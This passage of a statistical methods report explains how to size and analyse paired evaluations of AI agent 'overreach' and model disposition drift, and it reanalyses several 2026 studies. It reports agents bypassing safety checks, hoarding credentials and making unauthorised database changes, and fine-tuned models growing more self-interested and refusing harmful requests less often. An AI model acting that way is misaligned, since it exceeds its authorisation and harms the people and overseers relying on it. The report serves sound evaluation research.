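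| Scenarios | t value replacing 1.96 | False positives using 1.96 | False positives using the scenario bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.57 | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 60 | 2.00 | 5.5% | 5.7% |

At the 5% level, using the t distribution requires about two more scenarios than the normal formula, whatever the size of the study. With ten repeats, the developers need 35 scenarios instead of 33, and the power of their 30-scenario design falls from 77% to about 74%.

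Econometricians have studied the same problem in regressions on clustered data. Qiu summarises their finding that cluster-robust and cluster-bootstrap standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, which fits the 85% coverage with ten templates in Qiu's own data. CR2 helps by adjusting the variance estimate for the small number of clusters, and the wild cluster bootstrap helps by randomly reversing the signs of whole clusters' residuals. Neither adds information about clusters missing from the sample. When every scenario has the same number of repeats, CR2 gives the same standard error as a paired t-test on the scenario differences, so the developers don't need special software.

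With 100 or more scenarios, the choice of interval method matters much less. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation of a model that labels inputs, with 2,000 trials per setting. With five runs on each of 100, 200 or 400 inputs, resampling whole inputs gave 94.8% to 95.8% coverage. A normal interval based on the input averages did about as well.

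Resampling both the inputs and the runs within each input raised coverage to about 99%, because it counts the run noise roughly twice. The ICC in this simulation was only 0.025, and the excess coverage shrinks as the ICC rises. But in the developers' paired design with five repeats, run noise is still nearly half of the variance, so resampling at both levels would make the interval about 17% too wide. Compensating for that would take 37% more scenarios.

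### Six scenarios have to change

McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant pairs in the same direction to reach p < 0.05, since five give a p-value of 0.063. Suppose a safeguard lowers overreach from 2% to 0%. With one run per version, 300 scenarios would produce six discordant pairs on average, which gives about 56% power. Reaching 80% power would take 394 scenarios.

The normal formula gives 385, which is nearly right in this case. The normal test is less reliable than the formula. If 300 scenarios produce only four discordant pairs, all in the same direction, a paired t-test gives p = 0.045, but the exact test gives p = 0.125. The ordinary McNemar test also gives a significant result at the 5% level, because its statistic, 4²/4 = 4, exceeds the threshold of 3.84.

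Repeated runs make a scenario more likely to show a difference, but the increase is much smaller if the overreach is concentrated in a few scenarios. The next table assumes that version A's propensities to overreach follow a beta distribution with a mean of 2% and that version B never overreaches.

| Design | Chance that a scenario shows any overreach by A | Scenarios needed to expect six | Scenarios needed for 80% power |
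|---|---|---|---|
| One run per version | 2.0% | 300 | 394 |
| Ten runs, ICC 0.5 | 5.7% | 105 | about 140 |
| Ten runs, ICC 0.1 | 13.1% | 46 | about 60 |

The last column applies to the exact test when each scenario is run once, and to the sign-flip test, described below, when each is run ten times. In the developers' design of 30 scenarios with ten repeats each, an average of fewer than two scenarios would show any overreach if the ICC is 0.5. The chance that six or more would show it is below 1%.

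### No overreach in 300 runs

Suppose version B never overreaches in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper 95% confidence limit for its overreach rate is about 3/300, or 1%. This approximation is called the rule of three, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.

For 30 scenarios with ten runs each and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect of 5.5 leaves about 55 effective runs. The rule of three then gives a limit of 5.5%. This is only approximate, because the chance of seeing no overreach depends on the whole distribution of propensities:

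- If the propensities follow a beta distribution, the limit is 3.4%.
- If each scenario either never triggers overreach or triggers it about half the time, the limit is 5.0%.

The developers can't estimate the ICC from an evaluation with no overreach, because the results don't vary. They have to take it from elsewhere or use a limit that holds for every ICC. Counting each scenario once gives such a limit, of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. To show that the rate is below 1% for scenarios in general, they would need 299 independent scenarios with no overreach, and one run of each would be enough.

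The 1% limit is still valid for a regression suite made up of these 30 scenarios, but not for the situations that users will bring. If version B's average rate over the suite were above 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be below 5%, however unevenly the overreach was spread across the scenarios.

### Power by simulation

A simulation replaces the normal approximation with many artificial evaluations whose true change is known. For the developers' case, the steps are as follows.

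1. Set the rates (20% and 10%), the ICC (0.5), κ (0.8), the number of scenarios and the number of repeats.
2. Calculate each version's beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, add up to (1 − ρ)/ρ, and a is the rate multiplied by that sum. This gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 for version A, and a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 for version B.
3. For each scenario, draw two standard normal numbers with correlation c. Convert each number to a percentile, and take the same percentile of that version's beta distribution as its propensity.
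4. Adjust c until the propensities have a correlation of 0.8 in a large trial sample. With these rates, the highest possible κ is a little over 0.9.
5. Draw r runs of each version on each scenario from its propensity, and apply the planned test.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with new scenarios 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a margin of error of about ±0.8 points when power is near 80%.
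7. Give both versions the same average rate and repeat the whole procedure. The share of significant results is now the false-positive rate and should be close to 5%, or below it for an exact test.

In step 7, the two versions need the same *average* propensity but must differ on some scenarios. If their propensities matched on every scenario, τ² would be zero, and a test that wrongly treats runs as independent would appear to work.

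The simulated variance of the change should match (τ² + w/r)/n, which is 0.00138 for 30 scenarios and ten repeats. A mismatch points to an error in the code or in the assumed κ.

Bowyer and colleagues also start from correlated normal numbers, but they turn each one directly into a pass or a failure. This is enough for one run per version, but simulating repeated runs requires turning the numbers into propensities first, because all runs of a scenario share those propensities. The power simulation in Chandrahas's library has only one correlation setting, so it cannot vary ρ and κ separately.

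The beta distribution is a convenient assumption. With version A's parameters, it gives about half of the scenarios a propensity below 5% and about 4% a propensity above 90%. The first section's invented table has the same mean and ICC, but 10% of its scenarios always trigger overreach. A careful planner would run the simulation with both distributions and use the lower power estimate.

For some distributions of effects across scenarios, every test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a change raises overreach by 5 points on 95% of scenarios and lowers it by 95 points on the other 5%, so that the average change is zero. A random sample of 30 scenarios has a 21% chance of including none of the rare ones. In that case, with enough repeats, all the tests below would show a statistically significant rise. Only adding more scenarios would help.

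### Five tests for the same data

In the developers' pilot, which had 12 scenarios and four repeats, version B overreached 14.6 percentage points less often than version A. The conclusion drawn from this result depends considerably on which test is used.

| Test | Result for the pilot |
|---|---|
| McNemar on 48 pooled pairs of runs | p between 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Paired t-test on the 12 scenario differences | p = 0.13 |
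| Sign-flip permutation test on the same differences | p = 0.25 |
| Scenario bootstrap | 95% interval starts at exactly 0 |
| Mixed logistic model | depends on its random terms |

**McNemar on pooled runs** is invalid, as explained earlier. Its p-value also isn't well defined here, because it depends on how the analyst pairs version A's runs on scenario 8 with version B's. More repeats raise the false-positive rate, from about 14% at five repeats to 23% at ten and 36% at 20.

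Some analysts might instead reduce each scenario to a majority verdict and apply McNemar's test to the verdicts. This is valid but measures a different quantity. If an agent overreaches in 20% of runs on a scenario, a majority of five runs will show overreach only 6% of the time, so occasional overreach would nearly disappear from the results. One study found that with five runs per input, intervals based on majority verdicts almost never contained the single-run accuracy.

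**The paired t-test** suits most evaluations with 30 or more scenarios, if more than a handful of those scenarios show a difference. It gives a confidence interval in percentage points and uses the same variance as the sample-size formula.

**The sign-flip test** randomly reverses the sign of each scenario's difference and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the observed one. Chandrahas's library enumerates every combination of signs for up to 12 scenarios. In the pilot, only five scenarios differed, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/32, or 0.063. With one run per version, the test is the same as McNemar's exact test. The sign-flip test is the better choice when few scenarios differ, but it assumes that, if there is no effect, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely.

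The scenario bootstrap needs more scenarios than the pilot had. It is useful when developers want an interval for something more complicated than a difference in averages, such as a ratio of rates. Chandrahas checked his bootstrap intervals with 200 simulated trials. If true coverage is 95%, an estimate from that many trials has a margin of error of about ±3 points, which is too wide to detect the smaller shortfalls in the table of false positives.

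A mixed logistic model analyses the individual runs on the log-odds scale and gives each scenario its own starting level. It also needs a second random term, whose variance plays the role of τ², to let the safeguard's effect differ between scenarios. With the same variances and ten repeats, leaving out that term would produce false positives about 28% of the time. Even when the term is included, a dozen scenarios may be too few to estimate its variance, and the software may set it to zero. If version B never overreaches, the estimated effect has no finite value. The model is most useful when scenarios have unequal numbers of runs or the analysis has to adjust for other variables.

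The developers should choose a test before the first run. Otherwise they could pick whichever p-value in the table suits them.

### Looking at results early

Testing repeatedly at the 5% level as data accumulate raises the false-positive rate to about 8% with two tests, about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten. A team that adds a few scenarios, tests again and stops at the first significant result also raises its false-positive rate.

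Medical trials use stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For two looks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and below about 0.048 at the end. Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.029 at both looks, which makes stopping early easier but leaves less power at the end.

Small evaluations rarely gain much from an early look. With McNemar's exact test, a p-value below 0.005 requires at least nine discordant pairs, even if they all favour the same version. Halfway through the developers' design with one run on each of 121 scenarios, they would expect about eight discordant pairs in favour of version B and two against it, which gives p = 0.11.

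Interim looks at the data should follow new scenarios, not more repeats of the same ones. The standard thresholds rely on each stage adding independent data, but new repeats alone leave the variation from τ² unchanged. The simulation can handle either plan, with the developers applying their stopping rule in step 5 and checking in step 7 that the overall false-positive rate stays near 5%.

### The evalpower tool and its evidence

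*evalpower* is a Python library for working out how much can be learned from repeated runs of one model on one task. It calculates exact intervals for a failure rate, the upper limit on that rate after a series of clean runs, and the number of runs needed to see a failure. For example, it correctly calculates that 16 clean runs put the upper limit at 17.1%, and that a failure that occurs in 25% of runs takes 11 runs to appear at least once with 95% probability. Despite its name, it doesn't calculate the power of a comparison, and its documentation says that it is "not significance testing".

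The library comes from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), which gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software. Khurdi compared the database before and after each run and counted any unauthorised change as damage, which is close to overreach. No model damaged the database in every run of any task. In the main test, on three models not used to design the study, 42 damaging runs came from five combinations of model and task.

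Five combinations are too few to support the general claim in the title. Khurdi calculates that, given these five, up to 45% of damaging combinations could still fail every time. The five cover only three different tasks, and if tasks are the independent unit, the limit rises to 63%. Most of the study's tasks were also designed to produce damage in some runs but not others. Khurdi therefore limits the claim to the tasks tested.

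The paper reports that a single run misses the damage 80% of the time, averaged over 13 damaging combinations in the development data. The figure is 57.5% for the models kept out of the design, based on fewer combinations than the study had required in advance. Each development combination had only eight runs, so the individual rates are rough. One combination caused damage in three of its eight runs, but in only one of 16 when Khurdi repeated the test. Rare damage is also under-represented, because a combination that fails in 5% of runs has only a 34% chance of showing any damage in eight runs.

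Khurdi reports ICCs only for several models pooled, but the published counts allow a separate estimate for each model. The next table applies the pilot formula to the five models with full results.

| Model | Average damage rate | Tasks with damage | Estimated ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.1% | 3 of 20 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.9% | 1 of 20 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 1 of 20 | 0.13 |
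| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 1 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1 of 20 | 0.00 |

The first value is close to the developers' assumption of 0.5. The other four are lower, as expected for rare behaviour that no task triggers reliably. Each depends on a single damaging task, so it is very imprecise.

Pooling the same counts across tasks overstates the evidence that two models differ. Mistral Small caused damage in 26 of 208 runs and gpt-oss-120b in 12 of 224. Treating those runs as independent gives p = 0.009, but a paired t-test on the 20 tasks gives p = 0.21 and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.50. Khurdi avoids ranking the models by damage rate, partly because they ran on different providers' systems. The sign-flip test could not have supported a ranking of these two models, because they differed on only three tasks and three differences cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

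## How published refusal and overreach studies were sized

Before copying the size of a published paired evaluation, a team planning its first one can check what the published design could detect. Four studies from 2026 give enough detail to do this. *Overeager Coding Agents* measures overreach, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures refusals and related behaviour in chat models. The other two are useful for their power calculations for yes/no outcomes on shared tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes an experiment on whether an agent's earlier mistakes cause its later failures. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compare ways of passing a user's requirements from one agent to another.

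| Study | Paired units | Runs per unit and version | Treatment of related runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | 76 scenarios | 1 | counts all runs as independent |
| *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* | 288 saved states from 144 tasks | 3 | assumes an ICC of 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 144 pairs from 48 tasks | 1 | power plan counts pairs as independent, intervals allow for tasks |
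| Kaplan | 30 questions in six wordings each, or 35 single requests | 2 | resamples whole questions |

### 76 pairs in a test of consent text

*Overeager Coding Agents* ran Claude Code with three underlying models on 76 scenarios, each with and without the consent text described in the first section.

| Model | Overreach with consent text | Overreach without it | Published p-value | Lowest p-value these totals allow |
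|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 | 13 of 76 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 | 16 of 76 | 0.0044 | 0.00024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 | 12 of 76 | 0.035 | 0.0039 |

For GLM-4.6, the totals imply that all 13 discordant pairs differ in the same direction, so the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5¹³. For the other two models, the paper assumes the worst case, in which no scenario produced overreach under both wordings, so their published p-values are upper limits.

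That is a cautious way to test, but it leaves the next planner unsure of the variance. Sonnet could have had between 9 and 15 discordant pairs, so the variance of one scenario's difference could be between 0.104 and 0.183. A team that wants to detect a 10-point change would need 82 scenarios at the low end of that range and 144 at the high end. Publishing the four cells of McNemar's table would have removed the uncertainty.

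With this much disagreement between the two wordings, the minimum detectable change for 76 scenarios is roughly 10 to 15 points, and the measured changes of 12 to 17 points are not far above that. A design this small reaches significance mostly when the measured effect is large, so its significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Another reason to read the 17 points as an upper limit, given in the paper, is that the scenarios are a hand-picked set on which consent text is likely to matter.

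### What a seed changes

MiniMax's overreach rate without consent text was 21.1% (16 of 76 scenarios) with one random seed and 6.6% (5 of 76) with another. On the paper's larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 had rates of 12.8%, 11.4% and 12.4% with three seeds.

| | 76 scenarios, two seeds | 500 scenarios, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation expected from independent runs | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
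| Standard deviation observed | 10.2 points | 0.7 points |

The paper does not state what the seed changes for the 76 scenarios. If it only restarts the agent, the variation between seeds reflects run noise, but if it also rebuilds the scenarios, the variation includes differences between scenarios too. The appendix calls the three seeds of the larger benchmark "generator seeds", so they evidently produce new scenario variants.

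The gap on the 76 scenarios is larger than chance would usually produce, whether the scenarios were new or reused. If they were new, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017. If they were reused, the gap is even harder to explain by chance, because differences between scenarios would cancel; at an ICC of 0.5, it would be 3.7 standard errors. However, the paper may have singled out its least stable comparison, and at least one of six such comparisons would look this extreme by chance about 10% of the time. A change in the provider's model or settings could also have contributed.

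The instability affects the consent result. If MiniMax's rate with consent text stayed at 3.9%, the effect would shrink from 17 points to under 3 with the second seed.

The close agreement on the 500 scenarios suggests that run noise and the generator's random choices have little effect on the rate. It doesn't show how much the rate would change if other experts had written the scenarios, because the generator builds five variants of each of 101 expert-written scenarios, and a new seed presumably keeps the same 101.

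The larger benchmark can't provide an ICC for repeated runs either, because each of its 15 configurations ran only once on each of its 500 scenarios, for 7,500 runs in total.

### What 24 archetypes mean for 500 scenarios

The 500 scenarios belong to 24 archetypes, such as bypassing a safety check or hoarding credentials. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports the overreach rate for each archetype under one of the seeds. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overreached on 62 scenarios, and 45 of those came from five archetypes that make up about a fifth of the benchmark. It did not overreach on any scenario in ten of the archetypes.

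With archetypes as the clusters, the pilot formula applied to these counts gives a correlation of 0.28 between scenarios of the same archetype. The design effect is 7.0, so the 500 runs carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. For a claim about kinds of overreach beyond these 24, the 95% interval around the 12.4% rate is ±7.7 points, compared with ±2.9 points if the runs are treated as independent. For a claim about these 24 archetypes alone, in their present proportions, the interval is about ±2.5 points.

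A scoring fault may account for part of this clustering. In a check of 50 runs, human reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 overreaches that the automatic rules had flagged. The paper attributes the false alarms to a single archetype, in which the agent acts on files that may have changed since it checked them. That archetype has only 15 scenarios but accounts for 11 of the 62 overreaches. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.20. A scoring error that affects a whole family of scenarios looks like a property of the agent, so the scorer is worth checking first on the families with the highest rates.

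The paired test on 76 scenarios has the same weakness. The paper doesn't report how the 13 scenarios that changed under GLM-4.6 were distributed across archetypes. If they came from five or fewer, a sign-flip test on archetypes could not reach significance at the 5% level.

### How many pairs a 2.6-point effect would need

The effect of consent text appears to shrink to 2.6 points on the larger benchmark. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached on 14.4% of the 167 scenarios with no statement about authorisation and on 11.8% of the 169 that state explicitly what is out of scope. The two groups contain different scenarios, so the comparison is unpaired and differences between scenarios don't cancel out. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 10 points, which excludes an effect of 17 points on this benchmark but is compatible with no effect.

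The next table gives the number of scenarios needed to detect a 2.6-point difference with 80% power. The second and third rows assume an ICC of 0.5 and a κ of 0.8, as in the developers' plan.

| Design | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Different scenarios for each wording, one run | 2,640 per wording |
| Same scenarios for both wordings, one run | 1,588 |
| Same scenarios for both wordings, five repeats | 532 |
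| Same scenarios, one run, every discordant pair in the same direction | about 300 |

The benchmark provides every scenario in both wordings, so a follow-up could run all 500 both ways. With one run of each scenario in each wording, the minimum detectable change would be 4.6 points if the changes were independent across scenarios, or 8.3 points if changes within an archetype had a correlation of 0.1.

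The comparisons between agents are also less precise than the data allow. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, two other coding agents, overreached on 6.6% and 10.0% of scenarios when both used MiniMax. Fisher's test, which doesn't account for both agents facing the same scenarios, gives p = 0.066. If their results had a correlation of 0.4 across scenarios, a paired test would give p of about 0.01. Accounting for clustering by archetype could raise the p-value again, so the published figure could be either too high or too low.

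*SNARE* also runs each scenario once and uses Fisher's test, with 500 runs per combination of agent and model. At an overreach rate of 20%, this design can detect differences of about 7 points before any correction for multiple comparisons. But a bandit algorithm chooses the scenarios for each combination, favouring options that have produced better results so far. Each of the 24 archetypes receives between 15 and 30 runs. Two agents can therefore face different mixtures of scenarios, which may account for part of the difference between their rates. Developers comparing two versions of one agent should choose the scenarios in advance and use the same ones for both.

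### 864 runs that count as 432

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes an experiment that would pause an agent partway through a task, edit the record of what it has done so far, and let it continue. Comparing runs that continue from edited and unedited records would show whether past mistakes cause later failures. The plan's minimum detectable change is 8 to 10 points, corrected from an earlier figure of 4 to 5 points.

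The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. With 288 states and three repeats, each arm has 864 runs. Each task has two states, and therefore six runs per arm, so an ICC of 0.2 gives a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. That leaves 432 effective runs per arm, within the paper's range of 400 to 550. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/432), or 3.4 points, and multiplying by 2.80 gives 9.5 points.

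This calculation ignores pairing. The next table adds a correlation between arms, assuming that two states of a task are as similar as two repeats of one state.

| Correlation κ between arms | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the plan) | 3.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 1 | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |

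These numbers rule out the earlier claim of 4 to 5 points. Even with perfect correlation, run noise alone keeps the minimum detectable difference at about 6 points. A pilot estimate of κ could lower the minimum by at most about 37%.

Showing that a difference lies within the paper's ±5-point equivalence margins, with 80% power when the true difference is zero, takes about 1,650 to 1,700 effective pairs. The paper gives about 1,500, which is the number needed to detect a 5-point difference.

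Smaller replications with 36 to 48 states could detect only effects of roughly 20 points or more, so the paper treats them as checks on an effect's direction. By the same arithmetic, a replication with 48 states would get the direction right about 87% of the time if the true effect were 9.5 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so agreement in direction is fairly weak support.

The paper's measurements also show a problem with repeated runs. In an environment whose tools fail at random, the researchers restored saved states and continued them with a fixed script in place of a model. When five copies started from the same random seed, all five behaved identically in each of the 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Repeats that share a seed can all have the same tool failures,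 so they look more alike than independent runs would. Developers should give each repeat its own seed for the environment as well as for the model.

### 144 pairs from 48 tasks

Chen and colleagues plan their main comparison around discordant pairs, as McNemar's design requires. Testing each of 48 tasks under three kinds of attack gives them 144 pairs of runs. They expect 20% to 25% of the pairs to be discordant and calculate that the study can detect a difference of about 12 points with 80% power.

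They use a significance level of 1.67% because Holm's method compares the smallest of their three p-values with 5% divided by three. This raises the squared sum in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 10.5, so the study needs a third more pairs than it would for a single test at 5%. The formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 11.6 points at 20% discordance and 13.0 at 25%, which agrees with the plan.

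The calculation counts the three attacks on one task as three independent pairs, but they are probably related because they share the same task. The study also reuses a model's response whenever a request is identical to an earlier one, so the three conditions can share their first steps word for word. If the differences within a task had a correlation of 0.25, the minimum detectable change would be 14 to 16 points. If all three attacks always gave the same difference, it would be 19 to 21 points.

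The researchers do allow for shared tasks in their confidence intervals, by resampling whole tasks. Their p-values come from the exact McNemar test on pairs. When the two disagree, the interval is the better guide to new tasks. The plan has only 72 pairs for each additional model, which raises the minimum to 16 to 18 points even if the pairs are independent.

Stating the assumption as a discordance rate lets readers compare it with the observed share of discordant pairs once the results are in, whereas checking an assumed ICC requires repeated runs.

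### A refusal test with 35 requests

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful, and compared them with versions trained on correct advice. He tested three tendencies:

- declining chances to gain resources or influence that a task doesn't need ("self-interest");
- accepting being stopped or modified by the operator;
- refusing harmful requests.

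The first two tests each have 30 questions, with six wordings per question, and every version answered each wording twice. The refusal test has 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in one wording each. In comparisons that found little or no change, the minimum detectable change ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points for self-interest and 11.1 to 23.3 points for refusals. Detecting a 5-point change in refusals would take 173 to 760 requests.

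In the study, Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 78.6% after fine-tuning on *correct* advice. Kaplan describes the drop as within the noise. A similar comparison had a minimum detectable change of 14.7 points. At that precision, the test would detect a true drop of 8.5 points only about 37% of the time, so a team could easily release such a model believing that its refusals hadn't changed.

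The study also compares two sets of answers from the same model version, which should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero twice, as expected. Any pilot with at least two repeats already has the data for this null comparison, so it is worth copying. It checks run noise and the interval calculation, but it can't measure how much results would change with new questions, because both sets use the same ones.

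Kaplan's breakdown of the variance in each self-interest comparison is more useful for planning. In the next table, the noise share combines the model's randomness with the automatic scorer's. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the noise share by the share that comes from real differences between questions.

| Comparison with the version trained on correct advice | Change in points | Noise share | Share from differences between questions | w/τ² |
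|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without reasoning, all advice harmful | −42.9 | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Llama, all advice harmful | −30.6 | 86% | 14% | 6 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 75% harmful | −30.4 | 85% | 15% | 6 |
| Llama, 75% harmful | −18.6 | 98% | 1% | too high to estimate |
| Qwen with reasoning, all advice harmful | −12.1 | 88% | 13% | 7 |
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful | −1.2 | 100% | 0% | too high to estimate |

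These figures are closer to a safeguard evaluation than the capability benchmarks are, because they describe a change in what a model tends to do. The four usable ratios lie between 3 and 7. The developers assumed 4.3 in their plan and measured 2.9 in their pilot. At $20 per scenario and $2 per run, the cheapest number of repeats for ratios of 3 to 7 is between four and six. In the one comparison with almost no change, the differences between questions also vanish, as they would if κ were close to 1.

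The evidence is still limited because the shares come from only 30 questions, the models are chatbots without tools, and fine-tuning may change behaviour more evenly than a safeguard does. Answers to different wordings of the same question are also correlated. In these comparisons, that correlation multiplied the variance by up to 3.0, so 360 answers could provide as little information as 120 independent ones.

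For comparisons that found no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the data could not rule out. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was within ±3 points of the version trained on correct advice. He calculated these limits after the experiments and had not set his ±5-point reference margin beforehand, so they describe the data but do not count as passed equivalence tests. They also omit variation between servers, which changed the unmodified model's results by up to about 3 points, and this comparison used two servers. The ±3-point limit applies only to the tested setting, because the same model was 30 points worse without reasoning.

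An early trial by Kaplan suggested that self-interest fell by about 18 points. His main experiment, which used newly written questions, measured a fall of 12 points. He expected the estimate to shrink somewhat, since he had chosen self-interest for further study because its measured fall was large.

Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate of a rare behaviour from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. He adds that a well-known evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent units, however many answers each question receives.

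### What a report should state

Suppose a paper reports a fall of 8 points with a 95% interval of ±6, calculated from the scenario differences across 40 scenarios with five repeats each. A reader can calculate τ² + w/r as 40 × (0.06/1.96)², or 0.037. Detecting a 5-point change with five repeats would then take about 118 scenarios. Planning for another number of repeats also requires w. If w is 0.12, ten repeats would reduce the number of scenarios needed to about 80. Neither calculation is valid if the paper's interval treats all runs as independent.

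The most useful thing to publish is a small file with one row per scenario, because the next team can calculate everything else from it. Each row should give the scenario's family and, for each version, the number of runs started, completed, refused and scored as overreach.

Reporting counts alongside percentages also makes problems easier to spot. *Overeager Coding Agents* lists Claude Code with Sonnet at 27.7% of 500 runs in its main results, which would be 138.5 runs. Five of the 12 rates listed for 500 runs don't correspond to a whole number of runs, so they must have been calculated from a different total. The paper does report excluding runs that timed out for OpenHands, another agent in the study. With GLM-4.6, OpenHands overreached in 22 of 488 completed runs, or 4.5%. If all 12 missing runs had involved overreach, the rate would be 6.8%.

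Alongside the file, the text of the report should give:

- **The size of the design:** the number of scenarios n, the repeats r, and the number of scenario families.
- **The variances:** the within-scenario variance and ICC of each version, and τ² for the change, with an interval. A negative estimate of τ² should appear as it is.
- **The target:** whether the interval applies to these scenarios or to scenarios of this kind, and which units the analysis resampled or averaged.
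- **The conditions of the runs:** what a new seed changes, whether both versions ran at the same time on the same servers, and how the scoring rule treats crashes.
- **The original plan:** the change the team wanted to detect, the variances it assumed, and any equivalence margin, with the date on which it fixed them.

A study with one run per scenario can't report an ICC or τ², so it should report all four cells of McNemar's table instead.
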